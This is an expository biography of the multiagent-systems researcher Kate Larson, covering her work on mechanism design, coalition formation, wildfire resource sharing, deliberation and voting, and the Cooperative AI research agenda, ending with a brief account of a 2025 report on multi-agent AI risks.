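# Kate Larson: her career in multiagent systems, from Carnegie Mellon to Waterloo and Google DeepMind

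## From mathematics to a doctorate on agents with limited computation, 1997 to 2004

Kate Larson is a Canadian computer scientist who studies multiagent systems. She is a professor at the University of Waterloo in Ontario and a research scientist at Google DeepMind. An agent is a person or program that makes choices in pursuit of its own goals, and a multiagent system is a setting in which several agents' choices affect one another's results, such as an auction or a competition between delivery companies for the same contracts. Game theory is the mathematics of such settings. Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but when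 both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

In mechanism design, the designer chooses the rules of an auction, vote or market so that self-interested agents produce a good result. Social choice is the theory of combining many individual preferences into one collective decision or ranking, as in an election. Classical work in these areas mostly assumes that agents know what they want and can calculate how best to get it. Bounded rationality is decision making by agents with limited time, computation or information. In her doctoral work, Larson asked what happens to mechanism design when agents have these limits.

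According to her curriculum vitae, Larson earned an honours degree in mathematics from Memorial University of Newfoundland in 1997, along with the university's medal in the subject. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026), she said she had studied pure mathematics and that formal models first drew her in: "the idea that we could formally think about groups". She then became interested in preferences, and in how to decide with partial information or when unsure of one's own preferences. She said these were good mathematical problems that also reflected indecisiveness in her own life.

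She earned a master's degree in computer science at Washington University in St. Louis in 1999 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2004. Her doctoral adviser was Tuomas Sandholm, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Kate Larson*. She probably moved to Carnegie Mellon with him, since both gave addresses at Washington University in their 2000 conference paper, *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, and at Carnegie Mellon by July 2001. The University of Waterloo lists her thesis, *Mechanism Design for Computationally Limited Agents*, as technical report CMU-04-152.

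### Splitting agents into teams

Larson's first journal article, *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees* (1999), dates from her time in St. Louis. She wrote it with Sandholm, Martin Andersson, Onn Shehory and Fernando Tohmé. It considers a set of agents that can work in teams, where every possible team has a known or computable value. The task is to split all the agents into non-overlapping teams with the highest total value. Merging teams often doesn't help, so the best split may not be a single team of everyone. Larger teams need more communication, and their joint planning problem may be too hard to solve well in the time available.

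Sandholm and colleagues put the practical limit for trying every split at about 15 agents. Each new agent can join any existing team or start its own, so every split of the old group leads to several splits of the new one, and the number of splits grows much faster than the number of possible teams.

Four agents, A, B, C and D, can be split into teams in 15 ways. One split keeps all four together, seven make two teams, six make three, and one leaves everybody alone. By coincidence, there are also 15 possible teams. A split is worth the sum of its teams' values, and the same team appears in many splits, so seeing every team once is enough to guarantee that no skipped split is arbitrarily better than the best one seen. This takes only eight splits, the one that keeps all four together and the seven that make two teams, because each of those seven shows two new teams.

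The guarantee holds because the best split has at most four teams, and none of them is worth more than the most valuable team in the eight splits. The split containing that team is worth at least as much as the team itself, because Sandholm and colleagues assume that no team has a negative value. So the best of all 15 splits is worth at most four times the best of the eight. The ratio is exactly four if each agent alone is worth 1 and every larger team is worth 0, since the best of the eight splits then scores 1 and leaving everybody alone scores 4.

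Checking that ninth split, in which every agent is alone, cuts the factor from four to two. Each of the six remaining splits consists of a pair and two single agents, such as AB, C and D. AB has already appeared in the split AB and CD, and C and D have appeared in the split of single agents. The unseen split is therefore worth at most the sum of those two splits, and so at most twice the better one.

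For $a$ agents, the same search covers $2^{a-1}$ splits and guarantees a result within a factor of $a$ of the best; searching one more split halves the factor. Sandholm and colleagues proved that no other choice of $2^{a-1}$ or fewer splits gives any guarantee. The search covers only 0.44% of the splits for ten agents and 0.0000010% for twenty, though for twenty agents that is still more than half a million splits. The guarantee is also modest, since with twenty agents a split worth a twentieth of the best one would satisfy it. With more time, their algorithm works down from the split in which each agent is alone and tightens the factor, quickly at first and then more slowly. The earlier algorithms they knew of for the general problem searched too few splits to guarantee anything.

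The set-up assumes that a team's value does not depend on what the other agents do, which in practice rules out teams that compete for the same scarce resource.

Later researchers built on the result. *Approximate Coalition Structure Generation*, a follow-up on the running time, gives the time needed for an exact answer as proportional to $3^n$ for $n$ agents and confirms that any guarantee needs time of at least order $2^n$. *Minimum Search to Establish Worst-Case Guarantees in Coalition Structure Generation* describes the 1999 work as seminal but partial, because it left open the smallest search needed for any chosen guarantee. By 2004 Dang and Jennings had a rival algorithm that searched in a different order, according to *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014). Scopus, a citation database, lists 642 citations of the article by Sandholm and colleagues.

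Sandholm and colleagues also noticed a problem that arises when the agents divide the search among themselves, whatever its size. A self-interested agent will choose how much to compute, and on what, for its own benefit, so it will look for splits that favor it and ignore the guarantee for the group. The researchers designed a scheme to make such agents search the parts they receive.

### Computing as a move in the game

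Larson's doctoral papers build that choice into the theory. In them, deliberation means the computing or information gathering an agent does to learn what something is worth to it. (In her later papers, the word means discussion within a group.) *Bargaining with limited computation* (Larson and Sandholm, 2001) studies two agents that each have a planning problem too hard to solve exactly and might gain by pooling their problems. In the game, which Larson and Sandholm had set up a year earlier, each agent can use its computing steps on its own problem, the other agent's problem or the joint one until a deadline. The agents then decide whether to carry out the joint plan and how to divide the proceeds. A strategy specifies what to compute at each step, given the results so far, and what to offer at the end. In a deliberation equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its computing, its bargaining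 or both.

An auction shows why the enlargement matters. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, every bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to it can do no better than bid that amount, whatever the others bid. Economists like this format because bidders don't have to guess what their rivals will bid.

Now suppose a bidder has one rival and doesn't know what the item is worth to it. The value is either 2 or 10, with equal chance, and finding out costs 1. If the bidder doesn't find out, its best bid is the average, 6.

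| Rival's bid | Expected gain without finding out | Expected gain after finding out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | -1 |

If the rival bids 1, the bidder wins whether the item is worth 2 or 10, so the information is wasted. It is also wasted if the rival bids 11, because the bidder loses either way. If the rival bids 6, the information is useful, because the bidder can take the item when it is worth 10 and leave it when it is worth 2. Finding out is worthwhile only when the rival bids between 4 and 8. Truthful bidding is still right at the moment of bidding, but how much the bidder should find out first depends on the rival.

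Information about the rival is therefore worth paying for. If the rival is equally likely to bid 1, 6 or 11, the bidder does best not to compute its own valuation, for an average gain of 5/3. Knowing the rival's bid beforehand would raise the average to 2, so the bidder would pay up to a third of a unit to learn it. Sandholm had already pointed out that the usual logic of the second-price auction fails when computing is costly. Larson and Sandholm went further in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, presented in 2001, by letting bidders compute on each other's valuation problems. They found equilibria in which bidders do this at their own expense in every standard format they studied, including the English auction, although its open rising bids reveal some information for free.

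In a single-item second-price or English auction, whether bidders have a reason to work on a rival's problem depends on how their computing is limited. They have none if computing is free but must stop at a deadline. They may have one if each step has a cost. In first-price and Dutch auctions, working on a rival's problem is less surprising, since even perfectly rational bidders speculate about one another there.

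All of this work assumes that agents know a great deal about their own computing. Each agent has an algorithm that it can stop at any point and that gives better answers the longer it runs. It also has a performance profile, a table or tree of statistics from earlier runs, which it uses to estimate how likely each future result is, given the results so far. In the 2001 auction analysis, Larson and Sandholm made these profiles common knowledge and gave every agent access to the same algorithms. They wanted a fully normative model, one that prescribes the best possible use of limited resources, because an agent with a better option than the prescribed one might take it and upset the equilibrium. The drawback is that the limits apply only to the steps an agent spends valuing the item, and not to working out the optimal plan of steps, which may well be the harder calculation. A company with years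 of records on its routing software might come close to having such a profile, but a bidder facing an unfamiliar problem would not.

### The miscomputing ratio

When agents choose selfishly what to compute, they may lower the group's total welfare. In 2003, Larson and Sandholm proposed a measure of this loss in *Miscomputing Ratio*. They imagined a controller with full information who dictates what every bidder computes but lets bidders choose their own bids. The miscomputing ratio is the total welfare under this controller divided by the total welfare in the worst equilibrium that can arise when bidders choose their own computing, so a ratio of 1 means that selfish computing does no harm.

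For a second-price auction with free computing and deadlines, Larson and Sandholm reported that the ratio is unbounded if only the bidders' welfare counts, and exactly 1 if the auctioneer's income counts too. Suppose two bidders would compute valuations of 10 and 9 by their deadlines. Left alone, both compute, and the winner pays 9 and gains 1. The controller would forbid the weaker bidder to compute, so the winner would pay nothing and gain 10. Counting only the bidders, the ratio is 10, and it grows without limit as the two valuations approach each other. With the auctioneer's income included, the total is 10 in both cases. The unbounded ratio measures money passing from bidders to the seller, and a controller who keeps the second bidder out has much the same effect as a bidding ring.

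They then showed that a fee for computing can bring the ratio for the bidders down to 1. With a fee of 0.5 in the same example, the weaker bidder expects to lose and stays out without any controller. But their conclusion requires the fee to be smaller than the gap between the two valuations, and Larson and Sandholm's statement of the example permits larger fees. At a fee of 2, there is another equilibrium, in which the weaker bidder computes and the stronger one stays out because entering would earn it 10 − 9 − 2 = −1. The bidders' total is then 7, when 8 was possible.

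### The 2004 impossibility result

By the end of her doctorate, Larson had turned from studying existing auctions to asking whether a designer could build a better one. In *Mechanism Design for Computationally Limited Agents*, a talk at Princeton in April 2004, Larson (2004) described a "potentially hazardous gap" in game theory: agents with limited computation may have no incentive to behave as the designer expects. The main theorem on mechanism design is a negative result.

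Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, asked for four properties:

- The mechanism does not solve the agents' valuation problems for them (non-deliberative).
- In equilibrium no agent spends resources on working out another agent's valuation (deliberation-proof).
- No agent has an incentive to send a report that would convince the others its true valuation is impossible (non-deceiving).
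- Each agent's actions can affect the outcome (sensitive).

They considered only settings where an agent's valuation does not depend on what others know, where money simply adds to or subtracts from utility, and where the cost of computing adds up step by step and never falls. They also limited the analysis to value-based mechanisms, in which agents report only on valuations, in full or in part, as with sealed bids or yes-or-no answers to a posted price. Under these conditions, no mechanism has all four properties for every combination of performance profiles and costs.

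The task is easy without the demand for sensitivity, because an auctioneer who picks the winner at random gives nobody a reason to spy or lie. It is also easy if the mechanism may do the agents' computing for them. Agents could hand over their algorithms, profiles, costs and problem data, and a version of the revelation principle would still hold. That classical theorem says that truthful one-step mechanisms can do whatever other mechanisms do. Larson and Sandholm considered handing over the computing unrealistic, since the mechanism would need enough computing power for everyone.

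The proof depends on unequal costs of computing valuations. Suppose that an item is worth either 20 or 2 to Ann, with equal chance, and that she can find out which at almost no cost. It is worth either 16 or 0 to Bob, also with equal chance, but computing his own valuation costs him 3, while computing Ann's costs him only 1. Until he computes his own, he has no plan for using the item and values it at 0. In a sealed second-price auction, Bob can stay out and gain nothing, or compute his own valuation immediately for an expected gain of 0.5. If he instead computes Ann's first and continues to his own only if hers is 2, his expected gain is 1. Because this is his best option, the auction is not deliberation-proof.

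A designer might try to remove Bob's need to spy by having the auction release information as it goes. If that information does not reveal whether Ann's valuation is high, Bob will still either spy or wait. If it does, Ann has an incentive to deceive him. Suppose her valuation is 2. If her early messages show this, Bob computes, and half the time he outbids her, so her expected gain is 1. If she instead sends the messages that a valuation of 20 would call for, Bob gives up and she gets the item for free, gaining 2.

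The theorem shows that every value-based mechanism fails for some computing costs and profiles, but not how common these are among real bidders. The proof relies on a case where an agent can work on a competitor's problem at a lower cost than its own. Larson and Sandholm suggested two ways around the result. A multistage auction could go beyond valuations by advising each agent when to wait and when to start computing. Alternatively, the designer could allow agents to compute one another's valuations, and pay those with low computing costs to do it for everyone.

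## A professor at Waterloo: research, students, honours and offices since 2004

Larson joined the University of Waterloo as an assistant professor of computer science in 2004, the year she finished her doctorate. She became an associate professor in 2009 and a full professor in 2017, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professor Kate Larson appointed University Research Chair* (2019). She spent a sabbatical in 2012 as an invited professor at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, and was her school's director of undergraduate studies from 2020 to 2022.

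At first she stayed close to the subject of her thesis, publishing a paper in 2006 on reducing the costly information gathering that auctions can lead to. She then applied mechanism design to debates, in papers with the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan from 2008 to 2011. In these debates each agent holds some arguments, arguments can attack one another, and an agent may hide one that would hurt its case. Rahwan and Larson looked for ways of judging a debate under which an agent gains nothing by hiding an argument.

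At Waterloo, Larson regularly wrote papers with Robin Cohen. With their doctoral student Georgia Kastidou, they studied how websites could share their members' reputations, so that a reviewer with a good reputation on Amazon would not have to start again on TripAdvisor. Since the sites may have no reason to be honest with each other, the three proposed a system of payments that makes honest reporting each site's best strategy. CS-Can/Info-Can, the Canadian association of computer science departments, highlighted this work when it gave Larson a prize for young researchers.

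The agents in all these papers were mathematical. From about 2011, Larson also studied organizations and people who have to make a decision as a group.

### Lending firefighters

In Canada, each province and territory fights its own wildfires. No agency can afford to keep enough crews and aircraft for its worst year, and averages are a poor guide to what it will need. In 2011 the country had a third fewer fires than its ten-year average, but one of them burned into Slave Lake, Alberta, and destroyed more than 400 homes. Agencies therefore lend each other crews and aircraft under an agreement dating from 1982, as Larson, Tsang and McAlpine (2012) write in *Sharing of Fire Fighting Resources*. An agency that needs help calls the Canadian Interagency Forest Fire Centre, which passes the request on to the other agencies. They offer what they can spare, and the centre chooses among the offers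 and arranges transport.

Alan Tsang, then Larson's doctoral student, built a model of this system with her and Rob McAlpine of Ontario's Ministry of Natural Resources. They consulted the agencies and the centre between October 2011 and March 2012, and the centre gave Larson a $20,000 grant around that time.

Tsang, Larson and McAlpine write in *Resource Sharing for Control of Wildland Fires* (2013) that an agency that lends resources earns a payment and some goodwill. But fires may break out at home while its crews are away, and each additional missing crew does more harm than the last. The agency must also redraw its own plans under pressure to find out what it can spare. It has to do this work for everything it offers, even if the centre turns part of the offer down. The bidders in Larson's doctoral work similarly risked spending resources on information they couldn't use.

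Suppose that an agency needs 100 crews. Agency A offers 70, and agency B, which has 100 crews of its own, offers 80. If the centre has a fixed order of preference with A at the top, it takes 70 crews from A and 30 from B. B keeps 70 crews at home but has wasted the effort of freeing the other 50. If the centre starts with the largest offer instead, it takes all 80 from B and 20 from A, and B has only 20 crews left for its own fires. (Even under the fixed order, an agency that can fill the whole request alone goes ahead of one that can't.)

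Tsang and colleagues compared these two rules without trying to design a better one. They assigned numbers to the costs and benefits and plotted B's expected gain for every size of offer. Starting with the largest offer encouraged B to search harder and offer more, but it could also leave B with greater fire losses. The fixed order protected B from lending too much, because A's offer limited what B could lend.

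The cost of searching mattered a great deal. In their standard case, finding 50 units cost about 17, and lending them brought in at least 50. When they made the cost rise more steeply, the same search cost about 48, so B had little reason to offer much, whatever A did.

These numbers are illustrative, and Tsang and colleagues warned against drawing quantitative conclusions from them. They had no field trial, and they assumed that agencies truthfully report what they have found and that the agency in trouble asks for what it needs, though their interviews suggested that such agencies may ask for too little. The University of Waterloo's *Associate Professor uses game theory to battle forest fires* (2013) goes well beyond this work when it credits Larson with helping distressed agencies "gain a competitive edge", since the distressed agency in the model doesn't compete with anyone.

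Tsang and colleagues attributed most of the system's inefficiency to agencies' uncertainty about one another's resources and about future fires. Better forecasts might therefore help as much as a better rule for choosing among offers.

### Crowd workers who disagree

Crowd workers do small paid tasks online, such as sorting texts into categories. Researchers who use their answers often treat disagreement as error and take a majority vote. Larson and Edith Law, a Waterloo colleague in human-computer interaction, took part in a study of what happens when workers discuss their disagreements as a group, which the study calls deliberation.

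In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues used two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The 40 reviews were short, and earlier annotators had split three to two on each. In the other, workers read a sentence and decided whether it stated that a certain person had lived or died in a certain place. This task came with a written definition, and 25 of its 40 sentences had a known correct answer.

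The main experiment had 316 workers and ran in four sessions that started an hour apart. Workers first labelled ten texts alone. The system then put them into groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two, and each had to explain their choice in a text chat. After a second round of chat, everyone privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable", an option that let them keep their position without delaying the group. In the last session they saw what the others had decided.

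Many workers dropped out. Schaekermann and colleagues discarded 110 of the 418 groups and analysed the other 308. Of these, 206 still had all three members, and 102 had lost one, leaving two members on opposite sides. They counted a case as resolved only if all remaining members chose the same label.

Schaekermann and colleagues did not report what share of all disagreements was resolved. The closest figure they gave covers 136 groups that were split two against one. About half of these groups ended up unanimously adopting the majority's view, while the rest either stayed divided or adopted the lone dissenter's view. The researchers took this as evidence that their procedure discourages groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. The evidence is weak because the figure for the rest combines two different outcomes. If most of those groups stayed divided, dissenters may have given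 in far more often than they persuaded the others.

Disagreements were harder to resolve when workers attributed them to personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. More surprisingly, groups whose members all wrote about the same amount resolved fewer cases, and when they did agree, they were less often right. Three-person groups also did worse than pairs, with about half the odds of resolving a case after adjusting for the other factors. Schaekermann and colleagues suggested that three people are harder to coordinate. A pair also agrees as soon as either person gives way, whereas a trio split two to one agrees only if the dissenter gives way or both of the others do. The pairs were groups that had lost a member, so they may have differed from the trios in other ways.

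Schaekermann and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to find out whether discussion improved the answers. In one, 24 workers only reconsidered their labels. In the other, 26 workers saw who disagreed with them and then reconsidered without discussion. On the sentences with known answers, neither group did detectably better than workers labelling alone for the first time, but workers who had discussed the cases did significantly better than all three groups. The gain therefore seems to come from exchanging reasons, not from a second look or from seeing the votes. The comparison left out cases that a worker had marked "irresolvable", an option that was unavailable in the first session, and this may make the later answers look slightly better than they were.

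The study won a best paper award at CSCW, the main conference on computer-supported cooperative work, as the University of Waterloo announced in 2018. Its first author, Mike Schaekermann, was a doctoral student under Law and Larson and later applied the method to medicine. *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* (Schaekermann, 2020) reports a study of how 36 sleep specialists and other sleep health professionals argued over recordings. In another experiment, ten medical generalists diagnosed difficult cases more accurately after reading discussions among specialists. Schaekermann also simulated AI assistants that flag ambiguous cases and explain the ambiguity, and found signs that this helps people decide when to trust the AI's label.

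### Discussion and simple voting rules

In participatory budgeting, residents discuss projects and then vote on which ones their city should fund. In *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson (2023) used simulated voters to study how discussion before a vote affects the choice of voting rule.

Each election had 100 voters, 50 candidates and five seats, and each voter approved about ten candidates. Eighty voters formed a majority with similar tastes, and the other twenty formed a minority with different ones. Mehra and colleagues compared four rules. To see how they differ, suppose that all 80 majority voters approve A, B, C, D and E, and all 20 minority voters approve F, G, H, I and J.

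- Approval voting elects the candidates with the most approvals. A to E win, and the minority gets nothing.
- The Chamberlin–Courant rule maximizes the number of voters who have at least one approved winner. Four majority candidates and one minority candidate would satisfy it, but so would one majority candidate and four minority ones.
- Proportional approval voting counts a voter's first approved winner as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. A to E score about 183. Swapping one of them for a minority candidate raises the score to about 187, so the minority gets one seat.
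- The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal budget, here a twentieth of a seat, and lets supporters of a candidate pool their money. The 20 minority voters can afford exactly one seat.

The last two rules are fairer to minorities than approval voting but harder to explain. Proportional approval voting is also hard to compute, while anyone can check an approval count.

In the simulated discussions, voters took turns to speak. Every voter put a value between 0 and 1 on each candidate. A listener $i$ who heard speaker $x$ changed that value to

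$$(1-w)\,u_i + w\,u_x,$$

where $u_i$ and $u_x$ are the two voters' values and $w$ is the speaker's influence on the listener. The listener did this only if the two values were close enough, and some listeners were more open than others. Suppose a listener values a candidate at 0.4 and the speaker says 0.8. With an influence of 0.25, the listener moves to 0.5. A listener who ignores any view more than 0.3 away stays at 0.4. Speakers from the listener's own side had at least as much influence as speakers from the other side.

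The voters talked in ten groups of ten. Mehra and colleagues tried groups drawn from one side only, random groups, groups with the same mix as the population, and five rounds of discussion with new groups each time. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times.

They scored each elected committee by multiplying the voters' total satisfaction by the number of voters with at least one approved winner, each as a share of its highest possible value. A score of 1 is perfect. Without discussion, proportional approval voting scored 0.92 and the method of equal shares 0.917. The table gives the scores for approval voting and the average number of winners who, before the discussion, had been more popular with the minority than with the majority.

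| Discussion before approval voting | Score | Winners first favoured by the minority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838 | 0 |
| Majority and minority apart | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Random groups | 0.952 | 0.30 |
| Groups mixed like the population | 0.953 | 0.48 |
| Five rounds, new random groups each time | 0.984 | 0.65 |

After a single round of discussion in random groups, approval voting did better than both complex rules did without discussion. Discussion only among people on the same side was not enough to produce this result. Assigning groups so that people rarely met twice worked no better than assigning them at random, which is easier for assembly organizers.

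Larson made the same argument in her interview with AIhub. She said that some voting rules have excellent properties but are hard to explain even to experts, and that with a well-planned discussion, "you can get away with something really simple". The simulation results support her view, with some caveats.

Mehra and colleagues compared the results of approval voting after discussion with those of complex rules before discussion. Discussion improved the results of the complex rules too, so an assembly that already holds good discussions could still gain from a better rule. The study included only elections in which approval voting left a fair number of voters unrepresented before discussion, so the initial gap between the rules is probably smaller in elections generally.

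The scores measure how satisfied people are with the result, judged by the preferences they hold after talking. In this model, listeners can move towards a speaker or stay put, but never move away, so disagreement tends to shrink. Once everybody wants much the same thing, there is no minority for approval voting to leave unrepresented. The last column of the table is a useful check because it uses voters' original preferences. A fifth of the voters would be due one seat in five. They got about half a seat on average after one round in mixed groups, and about two thirds after five rounds. The figure came close to one, at 0.92, only when all 100 voters talked together, which Mehra and colleagues regarded as impractical.

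More agreement didn't help every voting rule. Mehra and colleagues also tested a fairness condition called extended justified representation. If a group is large enough to deserve some number of seats and agrees on that many candidates, at least one of its members must approve that many winners. The Chamberlin–Courant rule met this condition in 62.5% of elections without discussion and 92.7% after one round in mixed groups, but only 6.1% after everybody talked together. The likely reason is that one or two popular candidates then satisfy nearly all voters, and the rule doesn't distinguish between candidates for the other seats. Approval voting met the condition almost every time, even without discussion, but this is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, since a group of 20 passes if just one member approves of one winner.

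A simulation can't show whether real people would change their minds this much. The simulated voters were quite open to persuasion. The ranges Mehra and colleagues used imply that a majority and a minority voter started close enough to influence each other on roughly two thirds of the candidates. None of the voters lied about their preferences to sway others, stayed silent, or became more entrenched after an argument. The crowd workers were often harder to persuade, especially when they thought a question was a matter of taste, as the choice between a park and a library may be. Larson told AIhub that her group had no deployed tools for reaching consensus, so the work clearly still needs a trial with a real assembly.

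### Students, honours and offices

Much of this research came from student theses, and students are usually listed first on Larson's papers. Tsang finished his doctorate in 2017 with a thesis on voting in social networks. Ben Armstrong finished his in 2025 with *The Power of Experimental Approaches to Social Choice*. In the AIhub interview, Larson linked the work of a former student called Ben, presumably Armstrong, to a project she had just begun on using machine learning to find new rules for voting or dividing resources. Carter Blair, a master's student under Law and Larson until 2025, wrote his thesis on using language models and social choice to help groups reach a fair consensus.

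Larson received the Canadian association's young researcher prize for 2015. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected her a fellow for her contributions to the foundations of multiagent systems and her service to the field, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson elected as 2025 AAAI Fellow* (2025). She also shared a second best paper award that year at AAMAS, the main conference on multiagent systems.

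Waterloo made Larson a University Research Chair for seven years from July 1, 2019, according to the university's *Three faculty members appointed University Research Chairs*. That term ended in mid-2026. The Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research centre where she is a faculty affiliate, dates the chair 2019 to 2026 and mentions no renewal. It lists her professorship and her post at Google DeepMind as current.

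From 2013 to 2015 she was president of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), which runs the AAMAS conference. She has been co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* since 2020, first with Michael Luck and then with Michael Winikoff. She has also been a trustee of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) since 2022. Her 2025 curriculum vitae lists both roles as current.

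She was program chair of IJCAI 2024, held in Jeju, South Korea. She once woke in the night and realized that she was overseeing something like 20,000 people. She told AIhub that finding reviewers was the hardest part of the job, and advised her successors to start early and delegate.

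## Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI research programme, from 2019

According to Larson's curriculum vitae, she became a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2019 and kept her professorship at Waterloo. The Vector Institute still listed both posts in August 2026.

Her regular co-authors on DeepMind research include Marc Lanctot, Yoram Bachrach and Ian Gemp. All three co-wrote five papers with her from 2022 to 2025, on subjects such as agents that learn to negotiate and language models that reason about games. One returns to coalitions, the subject of her first journal article, and examines how to divide a team's earnings so that no subgroup would do better by leaving.

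### A research field for cooperation

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of AI research devoted to cooperation. Larson was the seventh of eight authors, all of whom gave DeepMind as an affiliation except Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford. They wrote a first draft in August 2019 and prepared the December 2020 version for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

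Dafoe, Larson and their colleagues defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The University of Waterloo credits them with coining the term, and they present it as their own. They acknowledge that the subject is older. In 1997, for example, Sarit Kraus argued for studying cooperation between agents whose interests partly conflict.

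Cooperative AI differs from AI alignment, which tries to make a machine do what its user wants. If two people with perfectly aligned assistants both want the last table at a restaurant, their assistants will be in conflict too. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and a machine, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between parties whose wishes all count.

They wanted researchers to pay more attention to mixed motives, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. AI's most famous successes in chess, go, poker and StarCraft came in two-player contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such contests are convenient because a player can look for a strategy that guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. But a program that trains only on them has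 no opportunity to learn to cooperate.

Dafoe and colleagues also argue that pure contests are rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 different games, and the great majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives two of the players a reason to team up. Yet in a rough keyword analysis, pure contests accounted for 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

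These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because 10–15% is still a minority and a count of possible games doesn't show how often each one occurs in real life. The better argument is that researchers need settings with mixed motives to study trust. Agents that share every goal have no reason to deceive one another or break a promise, and agents in a pure contest have nothing to gain from trust.

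### Four capabilities on the road

Dafoe and colleagues organize the field around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate all four with self-driving cars.

A self-driving car needs understanding to predict what other road users will do. It must judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, and whether another driver is trying to cross several lanes in a hurry. Some self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles had trouble with human drivers, who assert themselves by inching forward at intersections.

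Communication lets the car warn those behind it about debris, or explain that it has stopped in a narrow car park because a space is about to open. The car must also recognize a police officer's wave as permission to go. Communicating is fairly easy when everybody wants the same thing. It is harder in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and each would rather the other swerved. One driver can announce that they will keep going, but the other may pretend not to have heard, and the two may still crash.

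Agents sometimes need to make commitments because communication alone isn't enough. For example, suppose car A wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B will make room only if A keeps moving and doesn't stay in B's lane. Once A has the gap, it may no longer have a reason to keep its word, so B needs some assurance beforehand.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents betray each other even though both know the whole game, so more information can't help them, but a binding promise can. If one agent can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other can no longer gain by betraying alone. It must choose between mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal, so it cooperates. Contracts and reputations can make such promises credible, and tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors might too.

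Institutions are rules and customs that change the game for everyone. A city might set a congestion charge, or a navigation app might spread drivers across routes so that they all get home sooner. The app works only if no driver gains by ignoring its advice, which makes it a problem in mechanism design, Larson's field. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether machine learning could help design such rules, and cite a 2019 paper by Larson and her student Ben Armstrong on machine learning and democracy. They also caution that a rule found by machine learning may give better results but be harder to explain, and that people may trust elections partly because the count is simple.

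### When cooperation does harm

Dafoe and colleagues raise the objection to their own programme that better cooperators can also cooperate against others. For example, reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals trade with strangers, and bidders in an auction can agree to keep the price down.

Many of the same skills can also be used for coercion. An agent that understands what others want may also know their weak points, and one that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In Chicken, a driver who could commit to never swerving would beat any driver who couldn't. Researchers can't leave coercion out, because cooperation often depends on the threat of punishment. A contract, for example, is useful partly because a court can penalize whoever breaks it.

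They reply with the hypothesis that large increases in cooperative skill, if widely shared, tend to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. Improvements in coercion largely cancel out, just as two chess players stay evenly matched if both train, whereas improvements in cooperation add up. Over the long run, large cooperative groups also seem to have done better than small parasitic ones, from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states.

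None of these arguments is decisive. A side effect can be bigger than the main effect. For example, a cartel that raises prices typically costs its customers more than it earns its members, because some customers stop buying. Coercive skills cancel out only if both sides improve at a similar rate. States grew by conquest as well as by cooperation, so their size is weak evidence of how well everyone fared.

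Dafoe and colleagues treat the matter as an open question. They suggest looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. A contract that needs everyone's consent may be safer in this respect than a device that lets one agent commit itself without the others' consent.

### From cooperation to multi-agent risk

In May 2021 Larson and five others made the case for cooperative AI in a comment in *Nature*. Four of the six had worked on the 2020 agenda, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz joined them. Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues' *Cooperative AI* (2021) criticizes AI research for having long concentrated on individuals, and calls for a "deeply social" idea of intelligence. It also predicts, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), that research on other kinds of AI will probably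 not produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect. If that is wrong, the field is much less necessary, because developers could wait for more capable systems.

By 2025, companies were building agents on language models and giving them shared tasks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, sets out what could go wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, published the report in February 2025. Larson is one of 13 advisers among its 44 authors and gave guidance on the parts about conflict and unequal information. Authorship does not imply that she endorses every claim in it.

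Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a group of agents can fail. One is miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In one experiment, the researchers trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. When an ambulance approached from behind, the American rules called for moving right and the Indian rules for moving left. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, while two models without this training did so in 2 of 40. The result shows that two drivers can each be competent and still be dangerous together, though it is hardly surprising, since the researchers had taught the models opposite rules.

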